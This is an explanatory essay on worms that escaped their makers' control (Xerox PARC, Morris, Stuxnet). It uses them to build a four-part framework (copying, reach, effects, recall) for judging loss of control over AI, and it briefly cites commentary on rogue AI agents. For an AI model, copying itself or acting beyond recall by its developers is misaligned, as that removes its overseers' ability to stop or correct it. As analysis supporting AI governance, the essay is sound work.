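# Self-Spreading Malware That Escaped Its Makers' Control, and What It Shows About Governing Runaway AI

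## What a self-spreading program is and what it means to lose control of one

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, over a network or on removable drives, usually without any action by the computers' users. Researchers built the first ones in the 1970s as experiments. Students, criminals and governments have released others since, and some went further than their makers intended or could control. Three cases stand out. The Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988, multiplied far too fast. Stuxnet, a program for sabotaging Iran's uranium enrichment, turned up on computers well outside Iran in 2010. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine in 2017, crippled companies around the world.

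Many researchers now worry that an AI system might similarly copy itself or keep acting where its developers can no longer stop it. Whether the history of these worms can offer guidance on AI depends on exactly what kind of control their makers lost.

### Worms, exploits and payloads

A virus is code that attaches itself to another program and runs only when somebody runs that program, though in everyday speech the word covers any malicious program. A worm is a complete program that doesn't need to attach itself to another. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, point out that the boundary is a little blurred, since many early worms travelled by email and needed the victim to open an attachment. Worms that don't need anyone to click on anything spread far faster than viruses. Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine* (2003), put the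 infection rate of worms many orders of magnitude above that of traditional viruses, while the cures for both arrive at roughly the same pace.

Computers do not normally run code that arrives uninvited, so a worm needs a way in, usually a software flaw called a vulnerability. An exploit is code that uses the flaw to gain access or run commands. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. A patch is an update that fixes a flaw, and it protects only the machines on which it is installed. Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft web servers in July 2001, did not need a zero-day because it used a flaw that researchers had published a month earlier. According to Moore and colleagues, even after the outbreak most owners took sixteen days to fix the flaw, and thousands had not done so six weeks later.

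The payload is the part of a malicious program that does something to the infected machine, as opposed to the part that spreads the program. In ransomware, the payload encrypts the victim's files. A worm can do plenty of harm without one. Slammer, a 376-byte worm that spread in January 2003, had no malicious payload, but its copies overloaded networks with traffic. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists cancelled flights and failed cash machines among the consequences.

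### How fast a worm grows

The standard growth model for worms is an old equation from epidemiology. *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) applied it to Code Red, which generated internet addresses at random and tried its exploit on each.

Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and a the share of them that the worm has already infected. Let K be the number of new machines that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the very start, when nearly every vulnerable machine is still clean. As the outbreak goes on, more and more of the hits land on machines that already have the worm, so the useful rate per machine falls to K(1 − a). There are Na infected machines at work. In a short time dt they therefore add

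N da = Na · K(1 − a) dt,

and dividing by N and dt gives

da/dt = K a (1 − a).

While a is small, the last factor is close to 1, so growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / K. Later the curve flattens because hardly anything is left to infect.

Staniford and colleagues estimated K for Code Red at about 1.8 an hour. With roughly 360,000 vulnerable machines among 4.3 billion possible addresses, about one random guess in 12,000 finds a target, so an infected machine needs only about six guesses a second to reach that rate. The doubling time is 0.693 / 1.8 = 0.385 hours, or about 23 minutes. Under this equation, the ratio of infected to clean machines, a/(1 − a), grows by a factor of e^(Kt) in t hours. For the infection to spread from one machine to half of them, the ratio has to rise from 1/359,999 to 1, which takes ln(359,999) / 1.8 = 12.8 / 1.8, or about 7 hours.

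| Hours since the first infection | Infected machines | Share of the vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 37 | 0.01% |
| 4 | 1,300 | 0.4% |
| 6 | 43,000 | 12% |
| 8 | 300,000 | 83% |

The number of vulnerable machines has little effect on when the halfway point comes. If K stayed the same, multiplying that number by ten would delay it by only 77 minutes.

Measurements from the day fit this reasonably well. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that the worm began spreading at around 10:00 UTC and infected 359,104 machines in about 13 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new infections a minute. The fitted curve reaches its halfway point at 16:54, just under seven hours after the start, and the equation gives a peak of 2,700 new infections a minute.

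The Slammer study by Moore and colleagues gives a different figure for Code Red, a doubling time of about 37 minutes, which would mean a K of about 1.1 and more than eleven hours to the halfway point. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, objected that the simple equation leaves out the patching and filtering people did during the day and the congestion the worm caused. After adding both, they estimated that Code Red had infected about 60% of the vulnerable machines online by 19:00 UTC, where the simple equation gives 98%. This correction matters a lot for the end of the outbreak but much less for the opening hours, when somebody might still have stopped the worm.

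Nobody was in a position to act in those hours. A few dozen infected machines scattered across the internet are hard to notice. Someone who notices trouble at hour four and spends two hours working out what it is then faces thirty times as many infected machines as when they began. Moore and colleagues simulated defences against a worm like Code Red, under the generous assumption that every uninfected machine on the internet took part. Blocking the addresses of infected machines worked only if each was blocked within 20 minutes of infection. Filtering out the worm's code worked with a delay of up to two hours. Based on the experience of 2001, they judged that human administrators could not routinely step in within 24 hours. The model also came too late to guide a response, because Staniford (2001) first set it out in *Code-Red*, a message to a security mailing list, almost eight hours after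 the worm had switched itself off.

Patching slows a worm by lowering K. When Code Red began spreading again on 1 August, after many owners had patched their servers, its K was about 0.7, so infections doubled about every hour. That is still much faster than people can respond, and Slammer spread too fast for people to stop. It doubled every 8.5 seconds at first and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many sites began to filter its traffic within the hour, but *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) concluded that almost every vulnerable machine was already infected by then.

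### Four questions about control

Speed alone does not amount to loss of control, since a worm's author may want speed. The phrase has no settled meaning. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for one in the AI literature and in older safety-critical industries, and found meanings as different as a car leaving its driver's intended path, an aircraft leaving its flight path, and a leak of personal data. Even the two AI definitions with the broadest backing differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is stricter and requires that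 there be "no clear path to regaining control".

For a program that copies itself, the useful definition is more concrete. Its maker has lost control when the maker cannot govern the released program in at least one of four respects:

- Copying: does the maker still govern how fast the program multiplies?
- Reach: does the maker still govern which machines and networks it gets to?
- Effects: does the maker still govern what it does there?
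- Recall: can the maker stop it and call it back?

A maker can control a program without steering it by hand, by writing a limit into it beforehand, provided the limit holds. This fits *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026), which defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. The paper also lists too little reaction time and too little reach among the ways to lose control, and the arithmetic of Code Red shows how easily a worm's maker could run short of both. People can also lose control of a program that has no aims of its own. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) is mainly concerned with AI systems that seek power, but it allows that people can lose control of one that is merely unpredictable.

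The definition leaves out three things that people often run together with it.

Deliberate misuse is not loss of control in the sense used here. Chin and colleagues stress that control always belongs to somebody, and here that is the maker. If a thief's program steals what the thief wanted, the victims have lost control of their computers, but the thief still controls the program. The distinction matters in practice. *Technology Roulette* (2018), a study by the Washington security think tank CNAS of how militaries lose control of their own technologies, observes that deterrence discourages attacks but does nothing about accidents.

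An accident in which nothing spreads also doesn't count as losing control of a self-spreading program. A faulty program that wipes the one computer it runs on is a bad accident, but the damage stays on that computer.

Loss of control is hardest to define when the maker foresaw the damage and accepted it. Someone who releases a worm expecting it to hurt bystanders is reckless or worse, but the effects are within what that person chose. Makers seldom explain what they intended, so outsiders have to infer it from the code. Code Red's author remains unknown, but each copy was programmed to stop spreading at midnight UTC, which is decent evidence that the author intended a limit. Infected machines with wrong clocks kept spreading the worm after that time.

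Most worms carry no stop command, so their makers cannot recall them once they are released. The definition counts this as a loss of control, though one could object that the makers never had that control in the first place. By itself, it is a weak kind of loss. It starts to matter when the copying, the reach or the effects go wrong and the maker wants to stop the worm.

### The worm at Xerox PARC

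The best early test of the definition involved no malice. In the late 1970s, John Shoch and Jon Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where a local network connected more than 100 Alto computers. At night most of the computers sat idle, running a memory check. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes a way to use them. Shoch and Hupp took the name "worm" from the "tapeworm" in John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*.

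Their worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine and storing the number of machines the worm should occupy. The segments regularly sent each other status reports. If one stopped reporting, the others treated it as lost and replaced it. To do this, a segment checked whether another machine was idle and, if it was, sent it a request to restart and load the worm's program over the network. This required no exploit because the Altos were set up to accept such requests. As a precaution, the worm programs contained no code for using a disk, so they could not damage anyone's files.

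One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running on a few machines, and in the morning they found dozens of machines had crashed. Whenever somebody restarted the memory check on one, the worm took it over and it crashed again. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy had become corrupted on its way between machines, so that every new segment failed as it started up, which left the worm incomplete and still trying to take over more machines. They could not tell which machines held live segments, and some of the machines they needed to check were in locked rooms. They had worried about something like this in advance, and they used a separate control program to send out a packet that ordered every running worm to stop. All the worms stopped, leaving about 100 crashed computers around the building.

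Judged by the four questions, the makers had lost control of the worm's copying, since it was meant for a few machines and spread to about a hundred, and of its effects. They kept control of its reach, because it never left the pool of machines they had set aside for such programs. They could also recall it, although stopping the worm did not revive any machines. The loss of control was therefore real but partial, and it lasted a night. It would not count under the International AI Safety Report's wording, because there was a clear way to regain control. That seems a reason to prefer the four questions, which can be used to identify a failure of this size and which kinds of control were lost.

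The recall worked largely because the worm's makers could reach its network with one packet and had written the stop command before they needed it. Afterwards they added a "worm watcher", a program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that outgrew its limits. They also traced other causes of runaway growth, some of them ordinary. For example, if somebody unplugged the device joining two halves of the network while a two-segment worm spanned both, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the connection returned. With better checks in place, the worms ran without trouble, one of them for over a month.

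### A worm that obeys its author

Some criminal worms are designed to build a botnet, a network of infected computers that an attacker controls. Halstead and Righetti give the example of Storm Worm, which did not damage the machines it infected. Its operators used those machines to flood the websites of security companies and anti-spam groups with traffic until the sites failed.

For such a worm the answer to all four questions can be yes. The author wants as many copies as possible, anywhere they will run, and the copies attack whatever targets the author names. An author who can send the machines orders can presumably also order them to stop. The owners of the computers and the companies under attack have suffered a crime, possibly a very large one, but the worm has not escaped its maker's control. If the same author released a worm with no command channel, they could not recall it, though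 the other three answers might still be yes.

A worm is not safer for everyone else just because its author still controls it. Staniford and colleagues described how an attacker could send cryptographically signed updates to a worm after releasing it, so that its copies would accept new instructions only from the attacker. They warned that such a worm would remain a significant threat even after defenders had cleaned most of the infected machines.

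## Losing control of the rate of copying: the Morris worm, 1988

In November 1988 the internet linked about 60,000 computers at universities, companies and government bodies engaged in research. On the evening of 2 November, Robert Tappan Morris, a 23-year-old graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm onto this network. The worm had no destructive payload and did not damage any files. All the harm came from the number of copies, which had made many machines unusable by the next morning.

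### The night of 2 November

Eichin and Rochlis, who helped take the worm apart at MIT, describe it in *With Microscope and Tweezers* (1989). Cornell's mail logs showed somebody testing one of the worm's methods of attack from 19 October, then testing or launching the finished program at 5:01 p.m. on 2 November. According to an FBI account on MuckRock, Morris broke into an MIT computer from his terminal at Cornell and released the worm there to cover his tracks. By about 9 p.m. it had reached Stanford, and at 10:04 p.m. it infected the machine that connected Berkeley to the rest of the network.

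The worm had three main ways into a computer. Sendmail, the standard mail program, had a testing feature that let a sender supply commands in place of an address, and many sites had left it switched on. Finger, a service for looking up users, set aside 512 bytes for each request but did not check the length, so the worm sent 536 bytes, and the excess made the machine run the worm's instructions. The worm also guessed passwords, using account names, a built-in list of 432 words and finally the machine's own spelling dictionary. It then tried the passwords it had guessed on other computers where the same people had accounts. It could run only on VAX and Sun 3 computers with the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system or a close relative.

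*A Tour of the Worm* (Seeley, 1989) records the worm's effect on the main computer science machine at the University of Utah. The worm arrived at 11:49 p.m. Eastern time, when the machine's load average, the number of jobs waiting for the processor, was normally between 0.5 and 2. The load reached 16 in a little over an hour, and five minutes later the machine hit its limit of 100 running processes and became unusable. An administrator, Jeff Forys, killed all the copies, but 21 minutes later new arrivals had pushed the load to 27. Forys shut the machine down, but after it restarted, the load climbed to 37 while he was still killing copies.

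### The check that was supposed to limit the copies

In the growth equation for Code Red, a hit on an already infected machine has no effect, but on the Utah machine every hit could add another copy, so the number of copies kept rising until the machine had no room for more.

Morris had written a check to prevent this. Seeley worked out its steps from the decompiled program:

1. A newly arrived copy first tries to infect at least one other machine.
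2. It then draws a random number. One time in seven it skips the rest of the check and never takes part in it again.
3. Otherwise it looks for an older copy listening at a fixed place on the same machine. If it finds none, it becomes the listener itself.
4. If it finds one, the two copies swap random numbers, which decide the loser. The loser sets a flag telling itself to quit.
5. The loser does not quit until it has tried more than ten words from its password list. This takes at least 15 minutes, during which it attacks at least eight more machines.

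Suppose that 70 copies arrive at one machine over a night. On average, 70 × 1/7 = 10 of them skip the check and stay permanently. The other 60 eliminate each other until one is left, so the machine ends up with about eleven copies. Without the exception, Morris's check would have left one. The chance that none of the arrivals is permanent is (6/7)^5, or 46%, after five arrivals, and about one in 50,000 after 70. The number of permanent copies grows with the number of arrivals, without a ceiling, so 700 arrivals would leave about 100.

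Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, considered the one-in-seven rule the likely main cause of the overload. The rule alone can hardly explain the first hours at Utah. Filling 100 process slots in 77 minutes with only permanent copies would have required about nine arrivals a minute. Some of those processes were probably compilers, which each arrival ran to install itself, but it must also have mattered that the losing copies were slow to exit. If copies arrive once a minute, about a dozen losing copies are still running at any moment.

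Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, found that any error during the check also left a copy permanent. According to Eichin and Rochlis, if several copies reached a clean machine within a few seconds of each other, all of them would try to become the listener, one would succeed, and the rest would fail and remain permanently. On a slow machine the check could time out, with the same result. An overloaded machine therefore produced more errors, which left more permanent copies and slowed the machine further. Those copies also sent out more attacks, many of them back to the machines they had come from, because a new copy inherited no record of which machines its parent had infected.

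Spafford suggests that the one-in-seven rule was probably meant to protect the worm from impostors. An administrator who understood the check could have run a small program that imitated an older copy and made every new copy quit. Under the rule, one new copy in seven would skip the check. Seeley suggests a more innocent purpose, a precaution against a listening copy that had frozen. Both explanations are guesses from the code, though Spafford's fits better with the rest of the program, which disguised itself as an ordinary command interpreter, deleted its files and scrambled its text to hinder analysis. If Spafford is right, Morris weakened his own limit on the worm's growth to make it harder for others to stop.

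### Why Morris could not call it back

Shoch and Hupp had stopped their runaway worm at Xerox with a single packet, but Morris's worm had no equivalent. Spafford found no mechanism in the code for halting the spread, and the copies did not check for commands from Morris. About one copy in fifteen was supposed to send a single byte to a computer at Berkeley, perhaps to let somebody monitor the spread and perhaps only to cast suspicion on Berkeley. A programming error prevented any of these bytes from being sent. Even without the error, they would not have given Morris a way to send commands to the worm.

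Morris returned from dinner to find Cornell's computers sluggish, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*, a 2026 commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation that compares the worm with recent AI incidents. He briefly considered releasing a second worm to neutralise the first, then realised that others would have to contain it.

Morris could still tell people how to protect their machines. He phoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous message at 3:34 a.m. on Thursday to a mailing list that network specialists read. It began "There may be a virus loose on the internet" and listed three steps for stopping it: repairing or switching off finger, rebuilding sendmail without the testing feature, and switching off a service for running commands remotely. No defender is known to have worked out the finger attack by then.

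The message reached a mail relay within 15 minutes but got stuck there because the operators had shut the relay down to fight the worm. The mail headers that Eichin and Rochlis reproduce show that it left the relay early on Saturday and arrived at MIT at 5:59 that morning, more than 50 hours after Sudduth had posted it. Eichin and Rochlis themselves give a shorter delay of 20 hours, plus another six before the message reached MIT.

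That delay slowed the defenders considerably. Keith Bostic at Berkeley sent out a repair for sendmail just before 6 a.m. on Thursday, but that afternoon staff at Purdue University found that the worm had reinfected machines with the repair installed. It was getting in through finger. Edward Wang at Berkeley had worked out the finger attack by about 8 a.m., but his colleagues did not read his email until that evening or later. A detailed public description appeared only at 7:21 p.m., almost 16 hours after Sudduth's posting.

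Other warnings were also delayed. Spafford sent one at 8:18 a.m. that did not reach the University of Maryland until 9 p.m. Many sites had switched off their mail as soon as they learned that the worm used it, which Eichin and Rochlis call a serious mistake. Doing so cut them off from the repairs, and the worm could still get in by other routes.

Even a prompt warning could not have recalled the worm, because the administrators of thousands of machines would still have had to act, one site at a time. They had most machines back on the network by 8 November. Partly because of the confusion, the US Defense Department's research agency founded the first computer emergency response team soon afterwards. The last recorded infection attempts came in early December.

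### Where the figure of 6,000 machines comes from

Most accounts of the worm say that it infected 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet. The number comes from a television interview on the Thursday evening, when two MIT officials told a Boston crew that the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who worked with them, admit that the 10% "was a pure guess", though it seemed reasonable at the time. Some reporters explained that applying MIT's rate to the whole network would give 6,000, but others reported that the worm had hit at least 6,000 machines.

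The figure then gained official backing from the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress. The GAO's review of the incident, *Computer Security* (1989), states that the worm infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. The 2026 commentary repeats both the number and the 10%.

Applying one campus's infection rate to the whole network would be risky even if the rate were accurate, because sites differed widely. The worm attacked machines at the University of Pennsylvania 210 times in twelve hours without infecting any. Ohio State escaped because the worm could not run on any of its known machines. At SRI International, a research institute in California, staff shut down more than 120 machines in one centre and found the worm on between a third and a half of them.

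Spafford estimated that the worm infected less than 5% of the network, or fewer than 3,000 machines, but he does not explain how he reached that figure. Seeley wrote only of "hundreds or thousands". According to one report from Stanford, the worm reached most of the campus's Unix machines, which numbered about 2,500. If that was right, Stanford alone would account for more than 1,250 infections, a large part of Spafford's maximum.

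Nobody can now determine how many machines the worm infected, because it deleted its files, restarting a machine removed it, and many sites kept too few logs to tell whether they had been infected. A few thousand is a reasonable guess, and 6,000 is better read as a possible upper figure than as a count. This uncertainty does not affect the conclusion that control over copying was lost, because records from individual machines show that directly.

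### Accident or recklessness

The release was deliberate. Spafford pointed out that starting the worm required a complicated set of instructions, which makes an accidental launch hard to believe, and that the code was clearly designed to infect as many machines as possible. This evidence doesn't settle whether Morris intended the overload.

The best evidence that Morris did not mean to overload the network is that he made the worm check for copies already running on a machine. He would have had no reason to write that check if he had wanted an overload. Spafford concluded in 1988 that the author had failed to understand how the program would spread, rather than not caring. The overload also defeated the worm's elaborate efforts to hide, since administrators noticed it because their machines became so slow. The FBI account likewise describes a program meant to spread slowly and secretly. Eichin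 and Rochlis add a hint that Morris released the worm before it was finished. Some of its routines still had names that described what they did, which was an odd oversight when the program disguised so much else.

Seeley was less forgiving. He thought the limits might be deliberately weak, as a compromise between spreading quickly and staying unnoticed. He also noted that the worm's author had apparently abused an MIT machine left open to visitors and deleted a log that could have led back to him. By 1991 Spafford was also more cautious about motive. He wrote that the worm's author might have meant to clog the network after all, and that comments in Morris's code, reported by Cornell's investigators, suggested "even more sinister possibilities".

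Those investigators were a commission that Cornell's provost had appointed. They found that Morris had acted alone and that the worm was the work of neither a genius nor a criminal (Los Angeles Times, *Panel Gives Report on Computer Prank*, 1989), though a jury later convicted him. The commission called the release "a juvenile act that ignored the clear potential consequences" and found "reckless disregard" of them (Tech Insider, *Cornell Panel Concludes Morris Responsible For Computer Worm*). It also rejected the argument that Morris had done a service by raising awareness of security (Geymont, *WORM Commision Finds Morris Responsible*, 1989).

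The commission had little evidence of Morris's motive because he declined to be interviewed. The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus* quotes the commission's suggestion that the worm "may simply have been the unfocused intellectual meanderings of a hacker" absorbed in his creation. That is speculation, but the finding of recklessness does not depend on it. Morris released a program that could copy itself across the country and that he had no way to stop, and the risk should have been obvious to him whatever he hoped to achieve.

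Morris was reckless, but he also lost control of the copying. The commission described someone who ignored the consequences rather than accepting them, and the worm's check for existing copies suggests that he wanted far fewer copies than he got.

Morris also lost control of the worm's effects, but only because he had lost control of the copying. The worm ran as written on each machine, but dozens of copies running at once crashed computers, ended long-running jobs and made some research projects miss deadlines. GAO found no permanent damage, but warned that small changes to the program could have made it far worse.

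The evidence that Morris lost control of the worm's reach is weak. The worm infected only the kinds of machine it was written for and never crossed into the other types of network connected to the internet. It got into military computers, but it had no rule for avoiding them, and nothing in the code suggests that Morris meant to keep it out of any part of the internet.

Morris had no way to recall the worm once he released it. This mattered more than it would have at Xerox, where the machines were on one network and its owners could restart them all. Morris's worm was running on computers that belonged to other institutions, and only the people in charge of those computers could remove it.

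## Losing control of where a program goes: Stuxnet, 2009-2010

Stuxnet was aimed at one target, a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, and unlike Morris, its makers built in several limits on its spread. By September 2010 it had still infected about 100,000 computers, some 40,000 of them outside Iran. Sanger (2012), in *Obama Order Sped Up Wave of Cyberattacks Against Iran*, reported from interviews with unnamed officials that the United States and Israel had built it together, which neither government has acknowledged.

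### What the worm was for

A centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas in a very fast rotor. *To kill a centrifuge*, a study by the German control-system specialist Ralph Langner, describes Iran's centrifuges as an obsolete design that broke so often that the plant kept thousands of spares. The payload that spread in 2009 and 2010 made them break sooner. It sped the rotors up from their normal 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a standstill and brought them back up, which took them through speeds at which a rotor vibrates and can crack. Between attacks the plant ran normally. Langner thinks the makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually, because destroying hundreds at once would have revealed the sabotage, and to make Iran's engineers look incompetent.

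It is uncertain how well this worked. Officials told Sanger that the last series of attacks temporarily disabled nearly 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges then spinning, and that the operation delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. Other experts doubted the estimate of the delay. Langner points out that nobody outside Iran knows how many of the plant's controllers the worm infected.

Those controllers are small industrial computers that run machinery, and at Natanz they had no connection to the internet. Engineers program them from ordinary Windows computers, which often have no network connection either, and use USB drives to move files between those computers. The makers therefore needed a program that people would unknowingly carry into the plant. The *Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), a detailed analysis by the security company Symantec, suggests that the worm was meant to spread through an organisation's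 local network first, then travel by USB drive to the unconnected computers used to program the controllers. The makers could not count on sending it orders once it was inside, so every copy had to contain everything needed for the sabotage.

An earlier version had spread far less. According to McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues in *Stuxnet 0.5*, it was in circulation by November 2007 and travelled only inside project files for Step 7, the Siemens software that engineers use to program the controllers. A computer without Step 7 could not open these files, so it could not pass the worm on. Langner suspects that the makers later lost the ability to infect authorised staff's computers directly. The versions of 2009 and 2010 could also copy themselves through USB drives, shared folders, flaws in Windows and a Siemens database whose password was the same in every installation. The worm used four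 zero-days, two of them for spreading. One of those two, added in March 2010, ran the worm as soon as somebody viewed the contents of an infected drive.

### The limits its makers built in

Stuxnet could infect most Windows computers of the time, but its payload acted only on machinery that met an unusual set of conditions. It required one model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, the devices that set a motor's speed, from either of two manufacturers, one in Tehran and one in Finland. It then monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that includes an Iranian centrifuge's normal speed of 1,050 revolutions a second.

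Other limits restricted the worm's spread. It deleted itself from a USB drive once that drive had infected three computers, and it normally copied itself to drives only within 21 days of infecting a machine. It would not install itself or infect drives after 24 June 2012. All its methods of spreading needed a local network or a drive, so it could not attack random addresses across the internet as Code Red had.

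The cap of three limited how many computers each drive could infect, but not how many the worm could infect in total. If each infected computer passes the worm to just one new drive, and each drive infects three computers before the worm deletes itself, the number of newly infected computers triples at every step. After ten steps it is 3^10, or 59,049. The cap also did not limit copying over networks. The stop date set an end to the spread, but it fell two years after the worm's discovery. The check on the payload was more robust, because each copy could run it locally without knowing how many other copies existed or where they were.

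### How far it went

Infected machines with an internet connection contacted one of two web addresses disguised as football sites. Symantec began monitoring this traffic on 20 July 2010. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, about 60% of them in Iran. The true number was probably higher, because computers without a connection could not contact the addresses and Iran seems to have blocked the traffic from 22 August.

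The American oil company Chevron found the worm on its systems in July 2010. Mark Koelmel, a Chevron manager, doubted that the US government "even realized how far it had spread" and expected the operation to do more harm than good (Moody, *Stuxnet's Infection Of Chevron Shows Why 'Weaponized' Malware Is A Bad Idea*). The infection apparently caused no damage (Rozenshtein, 2012, *Stuxnet Infected Chevron*). Siemens acknowledged that the worm had reached 14 industrial plants in and outside Iran (Farwell and Rohozinski, 2011, *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*). The payload is not known to have damaged machinery outside Iran.

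### The dispute over why it spread

In Sanger's account, the officials who briefed President Obama in the summer of 2010 blamed a programming error that had let a new variant of the worm spread to an engineer's computer while it was connected to the centrifuges. The engineer then took the computer out of Natanz and connected it to the internet. The worm did not detect that it had left the plant and began copying itself around the world. One of the briefers suspected that the Israelis had modified the code, but Sanger writes that it is unclear who introduced the error. In an interview summarised in GBH's *Obama's Secret Wars Against America's Threats* (2012), Sanger said that he and his colleagues "had it backward" when they first assumed the worm was released on the internet in the hope that it would get into Natanz.

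Langner praised Sanger's reporting in general but thought this part made little sense. It sounded to him as if one of the sources wanted to blame someone else for "a non-anticipated side effect of a design feature".

The most useful evidence of how Stuxnet spread is a log that the worm carried with it. Each time it infected a computer, it added the computer's name, its network and the time to the log, so each captured copy holds the whole chain of infections back to the first. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* describes 3,280 samples that together record about 12,000 infections. All of these infections go back to five organisations with a presence in Iran, which the attackers infected ten times in total between June 2009 and May 2010.

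*Stuxnet* (2014), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, analyzed more than 2,000 samples and named the five. Four were Iranian companies that work on industrial automation. The fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, which developed Iran's centrifuges. *Iranian contractor named as Stuxnet* (2014) quotes Liam O Murchu, one of the Symantec analysts, as saying that "every Stuxnet sample we have ever seen originated outside of Natanz".

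O Murchu's point does not rule out an escape from Natanz, because a chain of infections that started at a contractor could still have passed through Natanz and come out again. The path of the largest outbreak is better evidence, because it can be explained without such an escape. On 23 March 2010 the worm infected a computer at Behpajooh, an automation company in Isfahan. A month later it spread from there to another network, which Kaspersky thinks belonged to Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker. It then spread to thousands of systems within two or three months and had reached companies in Russia and Belarus by July. The March 2010 variant accounts for 69% of the infections in Symantec's data, and Behpajooh is the only place where the attackers are known to have planted it.

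The samples do not rule out such an escape. They cover only about 12% of the machines Symantec had counted by September 2010, and Symantec warns that early infections are under-represented. Symantec also believes there was a fourth variant, which nobody has recovered. Langner (2011) found Symantec's analysis plausible but lacked the data to verify it. Kaspersky's later work is some reassurance about the analysis, since it drew on Kaspersky's own collection and supported the same five starting points.

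Other objections to Sanger's account are technical. Schneier (2012), in *Another Stuxnet Post*, passed on several from Larry Constantine, who had helped design some of Siemens' programming tools. Constantine argued that the worm could not spread across the open internet, and that a controller could not infect an engineer's computer because the controller held only the payload. Both points fit Symantec's findings, but they undermine Sanger's wording more than his basic story. An engineer's laptop could have picked up the worm from another computer in the plant and carried it to a different local network. Constantine also claimed that Stuxnet was never widespread, which is hard to reconcile with 100,000 infected machines. He later conceded that he might have some details wrong.

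The choice of first victims also suggests that the makers meant the worm to spread between organisations. *Countdown to Zero Day* (2014), by the journalist Kim Zetter, describes the attackers infecting five outside companies to get into a plant they could not reach directly. For this to work, the worm had to spread from the first company to its customers. It could not distinguish Natanz from other customers until it got there, so it was bound to reach others as well. The attackers also went back to Behpajooh twice and to another of the contractors once. Even so, Kaspersky concluded that the worm had spread to other organisations through "certain errors or design flaws" and that its makers had lost control of it.

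A discovery in 2026 adds some indirect evidence. The security company SentinelOne found a self-spreading sabotage program from 2005, possibly American, that corrupted the results of high-precision calculations (Paganini, *Fast16*, 2026). Like Stuxnet, it would infect many machines and act on very few. Analysts at Symantec and Carbon Black found that it interfered with simulations of high explosives only when the simulated material was denser than 30 grams per cubic centimetre (The Hacker News, *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations*, 2026). Uranium gets that dense only when an implosion bomb compresses it. Schneier (*Fast16 Malware*, 2026) considers the program probably American and writes that its makers used it against Iran. If so, somebody in the US government had been combining broad spread with a narrow payload for years before Stuxnet got out, and there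 is less need to explain Stuxnet's spread by an accidental change to its code. But the program's origin is an inference, and the program is not direct evidence of how Stuxnet left any particular building.

On balance, the contractor route explains the spread much better than the coding error does. Langner may be closest to the truth in calling it a side effect that nobody anticipated. The worm could have worked as written and still spread much further than its makers expected.

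### Lost control or restraint?

If the makers foresaw that Stuxnet would reach tens of thousands of computers abroad and accepted it, they were reckless but did not lose control. There is some evidence that they did foresee and accept it. Symantec says they may have accepted infections elsewhere as necessary to reach the target. Langner notes that the later versions were much easier to detect than the first, and concludes that the makers had come to accept the risk of discovery. He speculates that some of them saw a benefit in showing the world what such a weapon could do.

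The evidence that the spread was unwelcome seems stronger. The makers limited each drive to three infections, which they would hardly have done if they did not care where the worm went. The operation also depended on secrecy, and every extra copy made it more likely that a security company would find one. Sanger's sources said that the worm was never supposed to leave the Natanz machines. That can't be literally true, because the worm was planted at contractors, and officials had an obvious interest in calling the spread an accident. Still, Obama asked whether to shut the operation down, and Vice President Biden complained that the Israelis "went too far". Neither reaction suggests that the White House had expected the spread. The makers probably wanted the worm to move among Iranian companies and lost control of how much further it went.

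The makers largely kept control of the worm's effects. The payload did nothing at Chevron and would have done nothing at almost any other site. The infections still did harm. The worm hid its files from users and let whoever ran the two web addresses install any program on a connected machine, and owners had to pay to remove it. The makers also seem to have been less than certain that they could confine the damage. Obama asked whether the code could do damage outside the plant, and Sanger writes that the answers came back "in hedged terms", although according to GBH's summary, officials assured him that it could not.

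Stuxnet's makers therefore limited the damage it did but lost control of where it spread. Conscience need not have been their reason for limiting the damage, since a payload that wrecked pumps in Finland or Indonesia would have exposed the operation much sooner.

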